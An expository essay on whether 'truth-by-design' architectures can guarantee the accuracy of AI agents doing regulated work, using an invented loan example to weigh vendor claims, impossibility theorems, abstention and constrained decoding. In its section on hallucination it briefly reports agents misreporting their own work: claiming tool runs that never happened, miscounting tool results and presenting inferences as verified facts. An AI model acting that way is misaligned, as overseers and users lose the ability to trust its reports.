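# Whether truth-by-design architectures can guarantee the accuracy of AI agents in regulated work

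## What truth-by-design means and who claims it

Truth-by-design is the claim that a system's architecture ensures that its assertions are true, even when the language model inside it makes errors. Software vendors and researchers make such claims about AI agents that do regulated work, such as handling loan applications, insurance claims and securities trades. If such a claim is right, a bank could rely on loan files that a fallible model worked on. Bank staff who trust a false claim may stop checking statements that need checking.

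Truth-by-design is a descriptive phrase with no standard definition or recognised origin, and the designers discussed below describe their systems in other words. It resembles older "by design" labels. Stewart Gloster (2024), in *Information Integrity by Design*, modelled a framework for information on privacy by design and security by design. Starling Lab's *Authenticity by Design* is a set of strategies, dating from 2018, for embedding provenance data (a record of where an image or recording comes from) in media files. Truth-by-design is harder because it means achieving a result, while the older labels name a concern that designers should address from the start. For example, a photograph with a perfect record of its origin can still have a false caption.

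### Agents and hallucinations

A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. An agent is a language model that works through several steps, calls tools such as a database search or a calculator, and sends messages to people or other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job. For example, one might read documents, another do calculations, and a third write a letter.

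The architecture consists of the designer's decisions about the system around the model. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) sorts these decisions into groups. For a single agent, they cover its instructions, how it stores what it knows, and how it runs its tools. For several agents, they also cover which agents can reach which others, how they communicate, and how they collaborate. These decisions can be combined in a very large number of ways, but according to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), designers rarely search through the combinations and instead rely on intuition and manual design. An assessor therefore has to ask which part of the architecture is supposed to guarantee accuracy, because saying that the architecture guarantees it is not yet an argument.

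*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as fluent and confident text that no source supports. Because this definition depends on support rather than truth, an agent that makes up an applicant's income has hallucinated even if the figure happens to be right, but one that copies a wrong figure from a forged pay slip has not. Agents can also hallucinate about their own work. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) lists tool runs that never happened, wrong counts of what a tool returned, and inferences that the agent presents as verified facts.

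### What a false statement costs

In casual chat, the person who reads a false statement is usually the one who asked the question, and can ask again or look it up. But a lender puts its name to a loan file, and people who never saw the conversation act on it, sometimes months later. Similarly, a regulator's reviewers use a drug submission to judge whether a medicine is safe, and the judge and the other side expect to find a court brief's citations in the law reports. Răduță and colleagues call a hallucination in a consumer chatbot "an annoyance", but write that in a bank's loan workflow or an insurer's claims system it becomes a compliance incident or a wrongly paid claim. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) adds that when a single model works alone, nothing catches its mistake before it reaches later steps.

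Human review is the traditional way to catch errors, but it misses some. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that a book about truth still contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. This suggests that an invented quotation can get past careful readers several times, though one author's experience with one book can't establish an error rate for a compliance department.

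### The loan example

In an invented example, three agents process a loan application for a lender that caps monthly debt payments at 43% of monthly income. The first agent reads the applicant's documents and reports a monthly income of 4,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,600. The second divides the debt payments by the income and gets 40%. The third writes that the applicant meets the limit.

The applicant actually earns 3,400, so the real ratio is 1,600 / 3,400, or about 47%, and the applicant fails. An applicant with debts of 1,600 needs an income of about 3,721 to pass, so overstating this one field by a little over 320 is enough to reverse the outcome.

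The second and third agents did their jobs correctly. The first may have got the wrong figure by misreading a pay slip that shows 3,400, or it may have correctly read an outdated or forged pay slip that shows 4,000.

### Well-formed, source-faithful, validly derived, true

Discussions of accuracy often run together four properties that the loan example pulls apart.

A message is well-formed if it has the required shape, for example if its income field holds a positive number and no field is empty. Software can check this quickly and without error, but the check covers only the message's shape. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) gives the example of a data template that can guarantee the volume of a proposed trade is a whole number but cannot show that a trade of that size obeys the firm's policy.

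A statement is source-faithful if it agrees with the source consulted, whether or not that source is right. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, tested this property by planting false values in real tables. One altered table lowered Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634. Ren's system followed the altered tables every time in the comparison tests, so it wrongly certified Monte Rosa as the higher mountain. This counts as success because the tests measured whether a system would follow its source when the source conflicted with the model's memory.

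A conclusion is validly derived if it follows from its premises by the rules of logic or arithmetic. A proof checker can establish this. It is a small program, such as the kernel of Lean (a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify), that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the declared assumptions. Given an income of 4,000 and debts of 1,600, a proof checker would correctly accept that the ratio of debts to income is below 43%, but it could not establish that the applicant earns 4,000.

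A statement is true if it matches the world, which here means what the applicant is actually paid. The table shows how the three agents' work does on the four tests under each explanation of how the error arose.

| Property | Pay slip shows 3,400, agent misread it | Pay slip itself shows 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Yes | Yes |
| Source-faithful | No | Yes |
| Validly derived | Yes | Yes |
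| True | No | No |

The right-hand column shows the hard case for truth-by-design. Valid derivation guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and a system that has access only to the pay slip cannot detect that they are false.

### Who makes the claim

The theoretical case for seeking accuracy through architecture starts with the limits of the model. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model which continues text by statistical proximity cannot in principle guarantee factual accuracy, however carefully it is fine-tuned, so reliable systems must add a separate component that checks claims against the world. *Prove It, Part 1*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, makes the more practical argument that careful instructions to a model are informal contracts that nothing enforces, and that giving it retrieved documents makes hallucination less likely but does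 not eliminate it. Both arguments support adding something to the model, but neither shows that the addition will be enough.

Designers' claims about their own systems differ a lot in strength. Răduță and colleagues, who work at the software company FlowX.AI, describe its platform under the name HALO. They define "zero hallucination" as "a property a system enforces", by checking outputs and withholding those that lack support. But they also write that "Containment is not elimination" in their list of limitations, and accept that some hallucinations will still reach users. That is a reasonable engineering position, but a much weaker claim than the paper's title.

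Rashie, an independent researcher, and a co-author at a high school claim "mathematical certainty of policy adherence" for a design called the Lean-Agent Protocol. The code and a demonstration are online, and the paper mentions no product for sale. The claimed certainty is about whether an agent's actions follow the rules. In the loan example, such a check would find that the 40% ratio is below the 43% limit and let the application through.

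Ren, at the University of Chicago, also has no product to sell, and claims only that a system called EG-VAR offers "a path toward" eliminating hallucination. The system guarantees that no output is labeled "verified" unless it derives from a recorded tool call. This is the narrowest of these claims and, largely for that reason, the easiest to check. Ren expressly excludes from the guarantee some kinds of corrupted source data and whether the formal version of a claim means the same as the original sentence.

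The cloud vendor AWS makes its version of the claim in *Prove It, Part 2*, which promotes the automated-reasoning checks it sells as part of its Bedrock service. These checks use software to test statements against rules written in formal logic. AWS writes that, given a set of rules and an input, the result "is not a best ..." The proof takes the rules and the input, such as an income of 4,000, as given. AWS claims "up to 99 percent" accuracy for the whole process, rather than 100 percent, because language models translate the customer's sentences into logic before the proof begins.

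Other vendors hedge less. causaLens' *Agentic AI reliability* offers regulated industries facts "locked so no agent can fabricate or override" them, and a checkpoint that "fails closed, always". Locking stops agents from changing a fact, but it also preserves any fact that was wrong when it was entered. Scaled Cognition, a start-up that raised $100 million in June 2026, advertises "A model that will not give you a wrong answer", a claim that The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* treats with open scepticism. In remarks published by SiliconANGLE (2026), the company's technology chief, Dan Klein, said that reliability is "engineered into the architecture of our models". This places the guarantee inside the model, which the other designers consider impossible.

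LawZero, a nonprofit, makes a related claim that also relies on the model itself. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents LawZero's mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. An honest predictor can still be mistaken, so the system would not achieve truth-by-design even if it worked exactly as intended.

Earlier promises give some reason for caution. Damien Charlotin has tracked how legal-technology vendors advertise their handling of hallucinations. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most of the main vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Răduță and colleagues themselves cite a Stanford evaluation in which legal research tools sold as hallucination-free still fabricated citations.

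### Four kinds of guarantee

A verifiable guarantee is a property, stated with its assumptions, that an outsider can check without trusting the system's maker. Designers offer such guarantees on four grounds, and the word "guarantee" often leaves unclear which one they are relying on.

A guarantee by proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. In *Truth-Aware Decoding* (2025), several checking programs examine each word that a model proposes to add to a text, and only words that all of them accept are added. A checker is "sound" if it never accepts a word that would make a consistent text conflict with a given knowledge base. If every checker is sound, a text that starts out consistent with the knowledge base stays consistent after every added word. One sound checker would be enough for this, since every word needs its approval. The others are a safeguard, but they cause more words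 to be rejected. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only consistency with the knowledge base. If the knowledge base wrongly lists an applicant's income as 4,000, the text can repeat the error and still satisfy the guarantee.

A guarantee by cryptographic record concerns where a claim comes from. It relies on attested records, which are records of an event written and signed by a party other than the agent. The signature lets anyone confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, treats a claim as proven only if records of this kind support it. The claim is unproven if the evidence is missing or is only the agent's word, and failed if the claim is malformed or the evidence contradicts it. A signed statement from the employer would reveal whether the first agent had invented the 4,000, but not whether the employer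 had signed the wrong figure. Cryptography can also be slow. According to Basu, one family of methods, zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation, takes minutes per query, which is too long for an agent in conversation with a user.

A guarantee by procedure is a promise that certain steps took place: a gate ran, a second person looked, the system kept a log. The consultancy Thoughtworks proposes "truth contracts" for the points in an agent system where errors can enter. Each contract states what must be true at that point, how to measure it, how much deviation is tolerable, who owns it and what happens on a breach, and each needs tests that a computer can run. An auditor can confirm all of this from the records. But in the loan example, every step may have run on schedule and still let the wrong income through.

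A statistical guarantee is an error rate measured on a sample, plus the assumption that future cases will resemble the sample. A bank can use it to estimate how many files in a thousand will be wrong, but not which ones. Many systems combine a statistical guarantee with another kind, and the weaker part then limits the overall guarantee. The 99% that AWS reports for its checks measures the translation step, which comes before the proof. A customer who hears only the word "proof" will assume the whole process is as certain as its last step.

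## What a guarantee of factual accuracy would have to cover

A system that checks claims before releasing them can guarantee their truth only if everything between the world and the delivered sentence goes right. In the loan example, the final claim is that the applicant meets the 43% limit. Its truth follows if seven conditions hold:

1. The source is right. The employer really pays the 4,000 that the pay slip shows.
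2. The source is current and complete. The applicant has not taken a pay cut since the date on the slip, and the credit report leaves out no debts. A missing debt of 200 a month would raise the ratio from 40% to 45%.
3. The evidence really came from the source. The slip does say 4,000, and the agent did not misread it or make the number up.
4. The formal claim means what the prose says. Before software can prove a sentence, a person or a model has to translate it into logic that a computer can check. This translation is called formalization. If it compares monthly debts with yearly income, nearly everyone passes.
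5. The reasoning is valid. Dividing 1,600 by 4,000 does give 40%, and 40% is below 43%.
6. The system applied the right rule and read it correctly. The lender might have a lower limit for this type of loan, or its rule might count rent as a debt.
7. The delivered text says what the system checked. A letter that tells the applicant "you are approved" goes well beyond a check of one ratio.

A claim can also be true by luck when a condition fails, but a guarantee can't rely on luck. For example, if the applicant earns 3,800 and the slip wrongly shows 4,000, the real ratio is about 42%, and the applicant still meets the limit.

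### How the failure rates add up

Residual error is the share of accepted claims that are false in spite of all checks. Since a claim that meets all seven conditions is true, every false claim must break at least one of them. The number of false claims therefore can't exceed the number of failures, counted condition by condition:

residual error ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + f₇

Here f₁ is the share of accepted claims that break condition 1, and so on. Mathematicians call this the union bound.

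In an invented example, the source is wrong, outdated or incomplete for 1% of accepted claims, and the evidence did not come from the source for 0.5%. In 3%, the claim was translated badly or the rule was wrong or misread. None has faulty reasoning, because a proof checker verifies it. The delivered text differs from the checked claim in 1%. These rates add up to 5.5%, so at most 55 of every 1,000 accepted claims are false.

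The bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If one claim has both a bad source and a bad translation, the sum counts it twice, which can only make the bound higher than the true failure rate. If the failures were independent, about 5.4% of the claims would break at least one condition, so adding the rates overstates the total very little when they are small.

The proof checker set one of these terms to zero and left the others unchanged. If the agents' unchecked reasoning had gone wrong in 2% of accepted claims, the proof would have lowered the bound from 7.5% to 5.5%. If the reasoning is a single division, which ordinary software almost never gets wrong, the proof lowers the bound by almost nothing. The zero depends on the checker having no bugs, so the checker belongs to the trusted base, meaning the people, software and data that must be right for a guarantee to hold.

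An assessor who uses the bound needs a rate for every term. If nobody knows how often the sources are wrong, that rate could be anything up to 100%, and the bound is useless. Ren's exclusions from the EG-VAR guarantee leave out terms like this, and a user would have to get those rates elsewhere. The rates must also be for accepted claims, because they can differ from the rates for all claims. If a system mistranslates 10 of 1,000 claims, its translation error rate is 1%. If a filter then rejects 800 claims for missing signatures but accepts all 10 mistranslations, the rate among the 200 accepted claims is 5%.

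### Same records, different facts

The first two conditions are harder than the rest because a system may have no way to check whether they hold. For example, an employer may sign a pay slip for 4,000 because the applicant earns that amount, or because the applicant earns 3,400 and a payroll clerk typed 4,000 by mistake. Every message, log entry and signature is the same in both cases.

A checker that reads only messages and records gets the same input in both situations, so it must give the same verdict. If it accepts the claim that the applicant earns 4,000, it accepts a falsehood in the second situation. If it abstains, meaning that it refuses to assert a claim it cannot support, it avoids the falsehood but also withholds a true claim in the first situation. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a checker that accepts such files 70% of the time will be wrong in 70% of the cases where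 the clerk made a mistake.

This argument holds however the checker works, whether it relies on a proof, a better model or a human reviewer who sees only the file.

The lender can respond in three ways. One is to get another record that would differ between the two situations, such as a bank statement showing the monthly deposit. If pay slips and bank statements were each wrong 1% of the time, independently, both would be wrong in 1 case in 10,000. But if a forger alters both documents, the errors are no longer independent, and the lender faces a new pair of situations it can't tell apart.

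The lender can also state an assumption, for example that signed pay slips are correct. The guarantee then holds whenever that assumption is true, and the share of signed slips that are wrong goes into the sum above.

Or the system can make a weaker claim, such as "The signed pay slip shows an income of 4,000", which is true in both situations. If the lender's own rule defines income as the figure on a signed slip, compliance no longer depends on what the applicant earns, but the lender could still end up with a borrower who can't repay.

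The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't show that errors are common. Payroll mistakes of this kind may be very rare. The argument also doesn't apply to claims about arithmetic, because their truth doesn't change from one situation to another.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, formally proves the gap between records and facts. Karpowicz calls an answer grounded if everything in it follows from a body of authorized evidence. Whether an answer is grounded depends only on the answer and the evidence. Software can decide this if the answer contains finitely many claims and there is a procedure for deciding whether the evidence entails each one. But because a grounded answer can be false and an ungrounded one can be true, grounding, like source-faithfulness, does not determine whether an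 answer is true.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers make a more sweeping claim, that language models must hallucinate whatever their designers do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves this for a simplified world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function called the ground truth. The paper defines a language model as any computer program that always returns an output and learns from examples of questions with their correct answers. The model hallucinates if, however many examples it has learned from, its answer to some question still differs from the ground truth.

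The proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, in which each model appears once for every stage of its training, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines a ground truth whose answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model makes infinitely many errors. The argument also works for a list that contains only one model.

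The proof takes the models as given and then constructs a ground truth that they get wrong, so it shows that no model is right in every conceivable world. It doesn't show that a particular model is wrong about debt ratios in this one. Xu and colleagues reason that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This seems hasty, because the proof doesn't show that the constructed ground truth describes anything a lender would ask. They also name some concrete problems that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as listing every string of a given length, but a loan file contains nothing like that.

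*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. It points out that there are infinitely many mathematical functions that no computer can compute, yet computers are still very useful for the functions people need. According to Karpowicz, the paper shows that hallucinations become negligible when the training data are good and plentiful enough.

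The main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers models that learn only from question-and-answer pairs. They write that it is "inapplicable" once a system also draws on outside knowledge such as a database, though they leave open how well this works at scale. Truth-by-design systems are built to draw on outside knowledge, so the theorem supports their designers' starting point, that the model alone is not enough, but does not refute their conclusion.

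Karpowicz's impossibility theorem concerns how a model combines information from its parts. Karpowicz treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer, and uses a result from the economics of auctions and public goods to prove that four properties can't all hold when the parts contest a fact they share: the parts report truthfully, the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

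In a second version of the theorem, the parts report probabilities. Suppose two parts give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. A standard penalty for forecasts, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.11 for the first and 1.20 for the second, or 0.65 on average. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.6, which has a penalty of 0.51. Karpowicz counts the difference of 0.14 as confidence that the parts did not supply. If both parts had given 0.6, there would be no difference.

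A model can show excess confidence of this kind and still answer correctly. Karpowicz's toy model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet it has a similar gap, and the size of that gap changes if one divides the model into parts differently while its output stays the same. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove any answer false. An earlier version of the paper concluded that a trained model will always violate some aspect of a reasonable response, but the revision limits this to queries that meet the stated conditions. An assessor can learn more from the paper's distinction between grounding and truth than from the impossibility theorem in its title.

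In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a detector that learns only from correct statements cannot succeed for most collections of languages, where a language is, roughly, a set of valid statements. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also learns from errors that experts have labeled. A vendor whose detector learned only from approved loan files should therefore expect to be asked for examples of bad files.

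### What abstention gains and costs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) responds to claims that hallucinations are inevitable by arguing that this is true "only for base models". A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper also proves a lower bound on how often such models err. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

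But a system doesn't have to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues describe what is more or less a small truth-by-design system. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, but they add that once it answers a question outside its training data, some possible ground truth makes that answer wrong. The database system avoids this problem because it looks up or calculates everything it says. But it still relies on correct entries, and in the loan example the entry in doubt is the applicant's income. Abstention avoids the diagonal argument, but it avoids the argument from identical records only if the system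 abstains on every claim its records can't settle.

A system might abstain on most of the claims a lender cares about, so a promise of accuracy means little without a figure for coverage, the share of cases the system answers. A system that always abstains has zero residual error and zero coverage, and nobody would pay for it. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds the same trade-off in broad classes of languages: a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

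How many questions a model should leave unanswered depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for scoring tests that penalizes wrong answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If a model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering and should abstain. With t at 0.5, the same model would gain 0.6 points on average and should answer. Most current tests give no credit for abstaining, and according to Kalai and colleagues, this is why models keep guessing, even after a search fails to find the answer.

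Training can shift this balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, such training relies on the model's own uncertainty, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a confident response can still be factually wrong. For example, an agent that reads 4,000 on a clearly printed forgery has good reason to be confident in that figure.

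### Whether a proof can say anything about the world

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against relying on proofs of correctness to make software reliable. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, whereas proofs about programs never earn that trust because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. Proof checkers have since weakened this objection, because one small program can check proofs that no person would read. But people still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the one they wanted.

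Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof can show that a program is consistent with its model of the world, but cannot show that the model is accurate. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented the false alarm, because the specification didn't account for the moon.

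James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but that how a running computer will behave is an empirical question because the computer is a physical object. Several verification researchers replied angrily that Fetzer had misdescribed their aims. Of the three objections, Smith's is the most important for an assessor, because hardware faults are much rarer than wrong pay slips, and the proof takes a statement about the world, such as "the applicant earns 4,000", from the model without checking it.

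The dispute returned in 2024, when Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a three-part design for AI safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. Without one, they note, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not the effects of those outputs. They rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions stay hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. In the loan example, the division belongs at level 5, but a guarantee about the applicant's income needs a model of how pay slips are produced, including payroll errors and fraud.

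*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, names two critiques as the most substantive. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term.

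Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this gives about 90.5%, close to the 90% found above by adding up the failure rates. This reply is sound, but it turns a proof into an estimate that is only as good as the figure for ε.

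They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of catastrophic scenarios, but it doesn't apply to the loan example, because routine errors, such as a payroll clerk typing the wrong number, don't require a plan.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. This is the most useful of the three replies for regulated work. If a vendor documents its assumption that signed pay slips are correct, an auditor can test it by comparing a sample of slips with payroll and tax records, which isn't possible if the vendor says only that the system is "mathematically verified".

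Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing alone is inadequate when people actively try to break a system, because an attacker may find a case that the testers missed. This applies to loan fraud. A proof prevents attacks on the part of the system it covers, but an applicant can still use a forged pay slip to get a loan on a false income.

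## Constraining the form and order of agents' messages

An architecture controls an agent most directly by limiting the messages it can send. A message constraint is a rule, enforced by software, on the form, order or permitted content of those messages. One rule might require the income field of a loan message to hold a number, and another might stop an agent from sending a decision before a person has approved it. Software can apply such rules to every message, so they are often the most dependable part of an agent system. An assessor needs to know how far the rules also make the messages true.

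### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces the form of a message while the model is writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. For the agent that reads documents in the loan example, the method works as follows:

1. A developer writes a schema, which lists the fields of the message and the kind of value each may hold. Here the monthly income must be a whole number above zero.
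2. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about which characters may follow which.
3. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The software masks the tokens that would break the grammar, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. It scales up the other probabilities until they add up to 1 and picks the next token from those that remain.
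5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the message is complete.

Suppose the model has just written the name of the income field and a colon. It gives the digit 4 a probability of 60%, the digit 3 a probability of 25%, the word "about" 10% and the word "unclear" 5%. Masking removes both words, which raises the digits to about 71% and 29%. The grammar permits either digit, although the true figure is 3,400 and a 4 would begin the false figure of 4,000. The model also can no longer express doubt by writing "about" or "unclear". A developer can give it a way to do so by letting the field hold "unreadable" instead of a number.

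The software also has to look ahead, because a token can fit the grammar so far and still make a valid output impossible. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", their system masks the plus sign, because adding it would leave an even 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the model could still write 1+221.

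Constrained decoding provably ensures that every completed message matches the grammar, whatever the model would otherwise have written. This guarantee assumes that the software has no bugs and that the message doesn't hit a length limit halfway through. Ordinary grammars constrain only form. Nagy and colleagues extend the method to some properties of meaning, such as whether a program is equivalent to a reference program, but software can check these properties without any information about the world outside the text.

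### The loan message passes every check

The agent that reads the documents might send this message:

```
{"applicant": "A-17", "monthly_income": 4000,
 "monthly_debt": 1600, "source": "pay slip"}
```

The table compares it with the same message carrying the applicant's real income.

| Check | Income given as 4,000 (false) | Income given as 3,400 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| All four fields are present | Pass | Pass |
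| Income and debts are whole numbers above zero | Pass | Pass |
| Income is between 500 and 50,000 | Pass | Pass |
| The source is a permitted type of document | Pass | Pass |
| The agent opened the pay slip before sending the message | Pass | Pass |
| Debts are at most 43% of income | Pass | Fail |

Only the lender's own debt limit distinguishes the two messages, and the false message is the one that passes. Narrowing the range of permitted incomes wouldn't help, because both figures are ordinary salaries. To catch a misread pay slip, the system would have to compare the number with a signed record of the slip, which would check evidence rather than form.

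### Tests of validity and correctness

Several studies from 2026 measured separately whether a message was valid, meaning that it matched its schema, and whether its content was correct.

Chavan (2026), *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave 14 tasks, such as extracting the fields of a receipt, to five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count roughly indicates its size.) Without enforcing the output format, each model produced between 11 and 14 valid answers. With enforcement, every model produced 14. Content also improved, and one model with a billion parameters went from 77% to 99% correct. Some models had written a price as text instead of a number, and enforcement fixed those answers completely.

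Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search, with or without enforcement. The schema accepted this because it required at least one action. Another model produced both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This output still got full marks because the scoring only checked whether each field was present. Fourteen handmade tasks are too few to give reliable error rates, but these two cases show how an empty or incomplete answer can pass the checks.

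Enforcement can also make the content worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 synthetic problems in each of five output formats. With only a prompt instruction to use JSON, a common data format, 61.5% of the answers were valid and 19.7% were correct. When the decoder enforced a minimal schema, 100% were valid but 11.0% were correct.

The loss is smaller than it looks, because many of the correct answers in the unenforced condition were malformed and software couldn't have used them. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the errors became harder to notice. A system that accepts every valid message would have accepted 61.5% of the unenforced answers, and about 80% of those were wrong. With enforcement, it would have accepted every answer, and 89% were wrong, so coverage and residual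 error both rose.

In Ray's calendar test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for the format and 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. This comparison is cleaner because every message was valid under both conditions. Almost all the extra errors were wrong durations. In one case the model booked a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which is still a valid calendar entry.

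Masking can do this because it pushes a model towards continuations the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Avinash Reddy and colleagues with showing that the distortion depends on the feasible mass, the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. A standard measure of the distortion is −ln π, where π is the feasible mass. In the income example, π was 0.85 and the distortion was about 0.16. If a small model tends to work through some steps before answering, the permitted tokens might have a total probability of only 2%, and the distortion would be 3.9. As a remedy, Ray suggests letting the model reason freely and applying the schema at the end. In a smaller test with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% under direct enforcement, and every message was still valid.

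Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested function calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing valid calls raised validity from 0.845 to 1.000 and accuracy from 0.520 to 0.575. If nothing else changed, only about a third of the calls that enforcement repaired were correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't change their accuracy, which was about 0.55. Verma used 40 items per category in each of five runs, and left out a fourth model because the scoring software couldn't read its output format.

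The same test included requests for which no function was suitable, where the right response was to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%, although the two models were similarly accurate on ordinary calls. Checking only the validity of calls would not have revealed this problem with Mistral-7B.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) disputes that enforcement harms answers. It offers a proof that enforcement does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and reports gains of up to 17.4% in tests under those conditions. This is hard to reconcile with Ray's calendar test or Verma's results on school mathematics problems. In Verma's tests, enforcing JSON instead of only requesting it cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.5% to 55.2%, though Qwen3-8B lost just 1.2 points. The effect seems to vary a lot between models, and one of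 Ray's three improved under enforcement. Chavan, Ray and Verma did not test these effects on any model much larger than 20 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may lose less. The safest course is to ask a vendor for separate figures for validity and correctness, measured on its deployed model with and without enforcement.

### Masking against a knowledge base

*Truth-Aware Decoding* applies masking to content as well as form. Its checkers consult a knowledge base and mask the tokens they reject. The system picks the most probable of the remaining tokens, or stops if there are none. A more cautious version adds up the probabilities of the approved tokens. If the total falls below a threshold, it retrieves more documents and abstains if they don't help.

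The soundness proof is by induction on the length of the text. An empty text is consistent with the knowledge base, and a sound checker approves a token only if adding it keeps a consistent text consistent, so the text is consistent at every length. Combining checkers preserves this property because the system keeps only the tokens that all of them approve, and an extra checker can only remove tokens from that set. However, if any one checker wrongly rejects a token in a true statement, the system cannot write that statement.

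The theorem requires little of the knowledge base, which in the Lean version is simply a set of permitted token sequences. The demonstration uses only three tokens, "fact", "support" and "filler", and permits every sequence without "filler". The verified program then writes "fact" three times, which satisfies the theorem. The paper also gives accuracy figures of 72% without the filter and 89% with it, but presents them as a numerical example and describes no experiment behind them.

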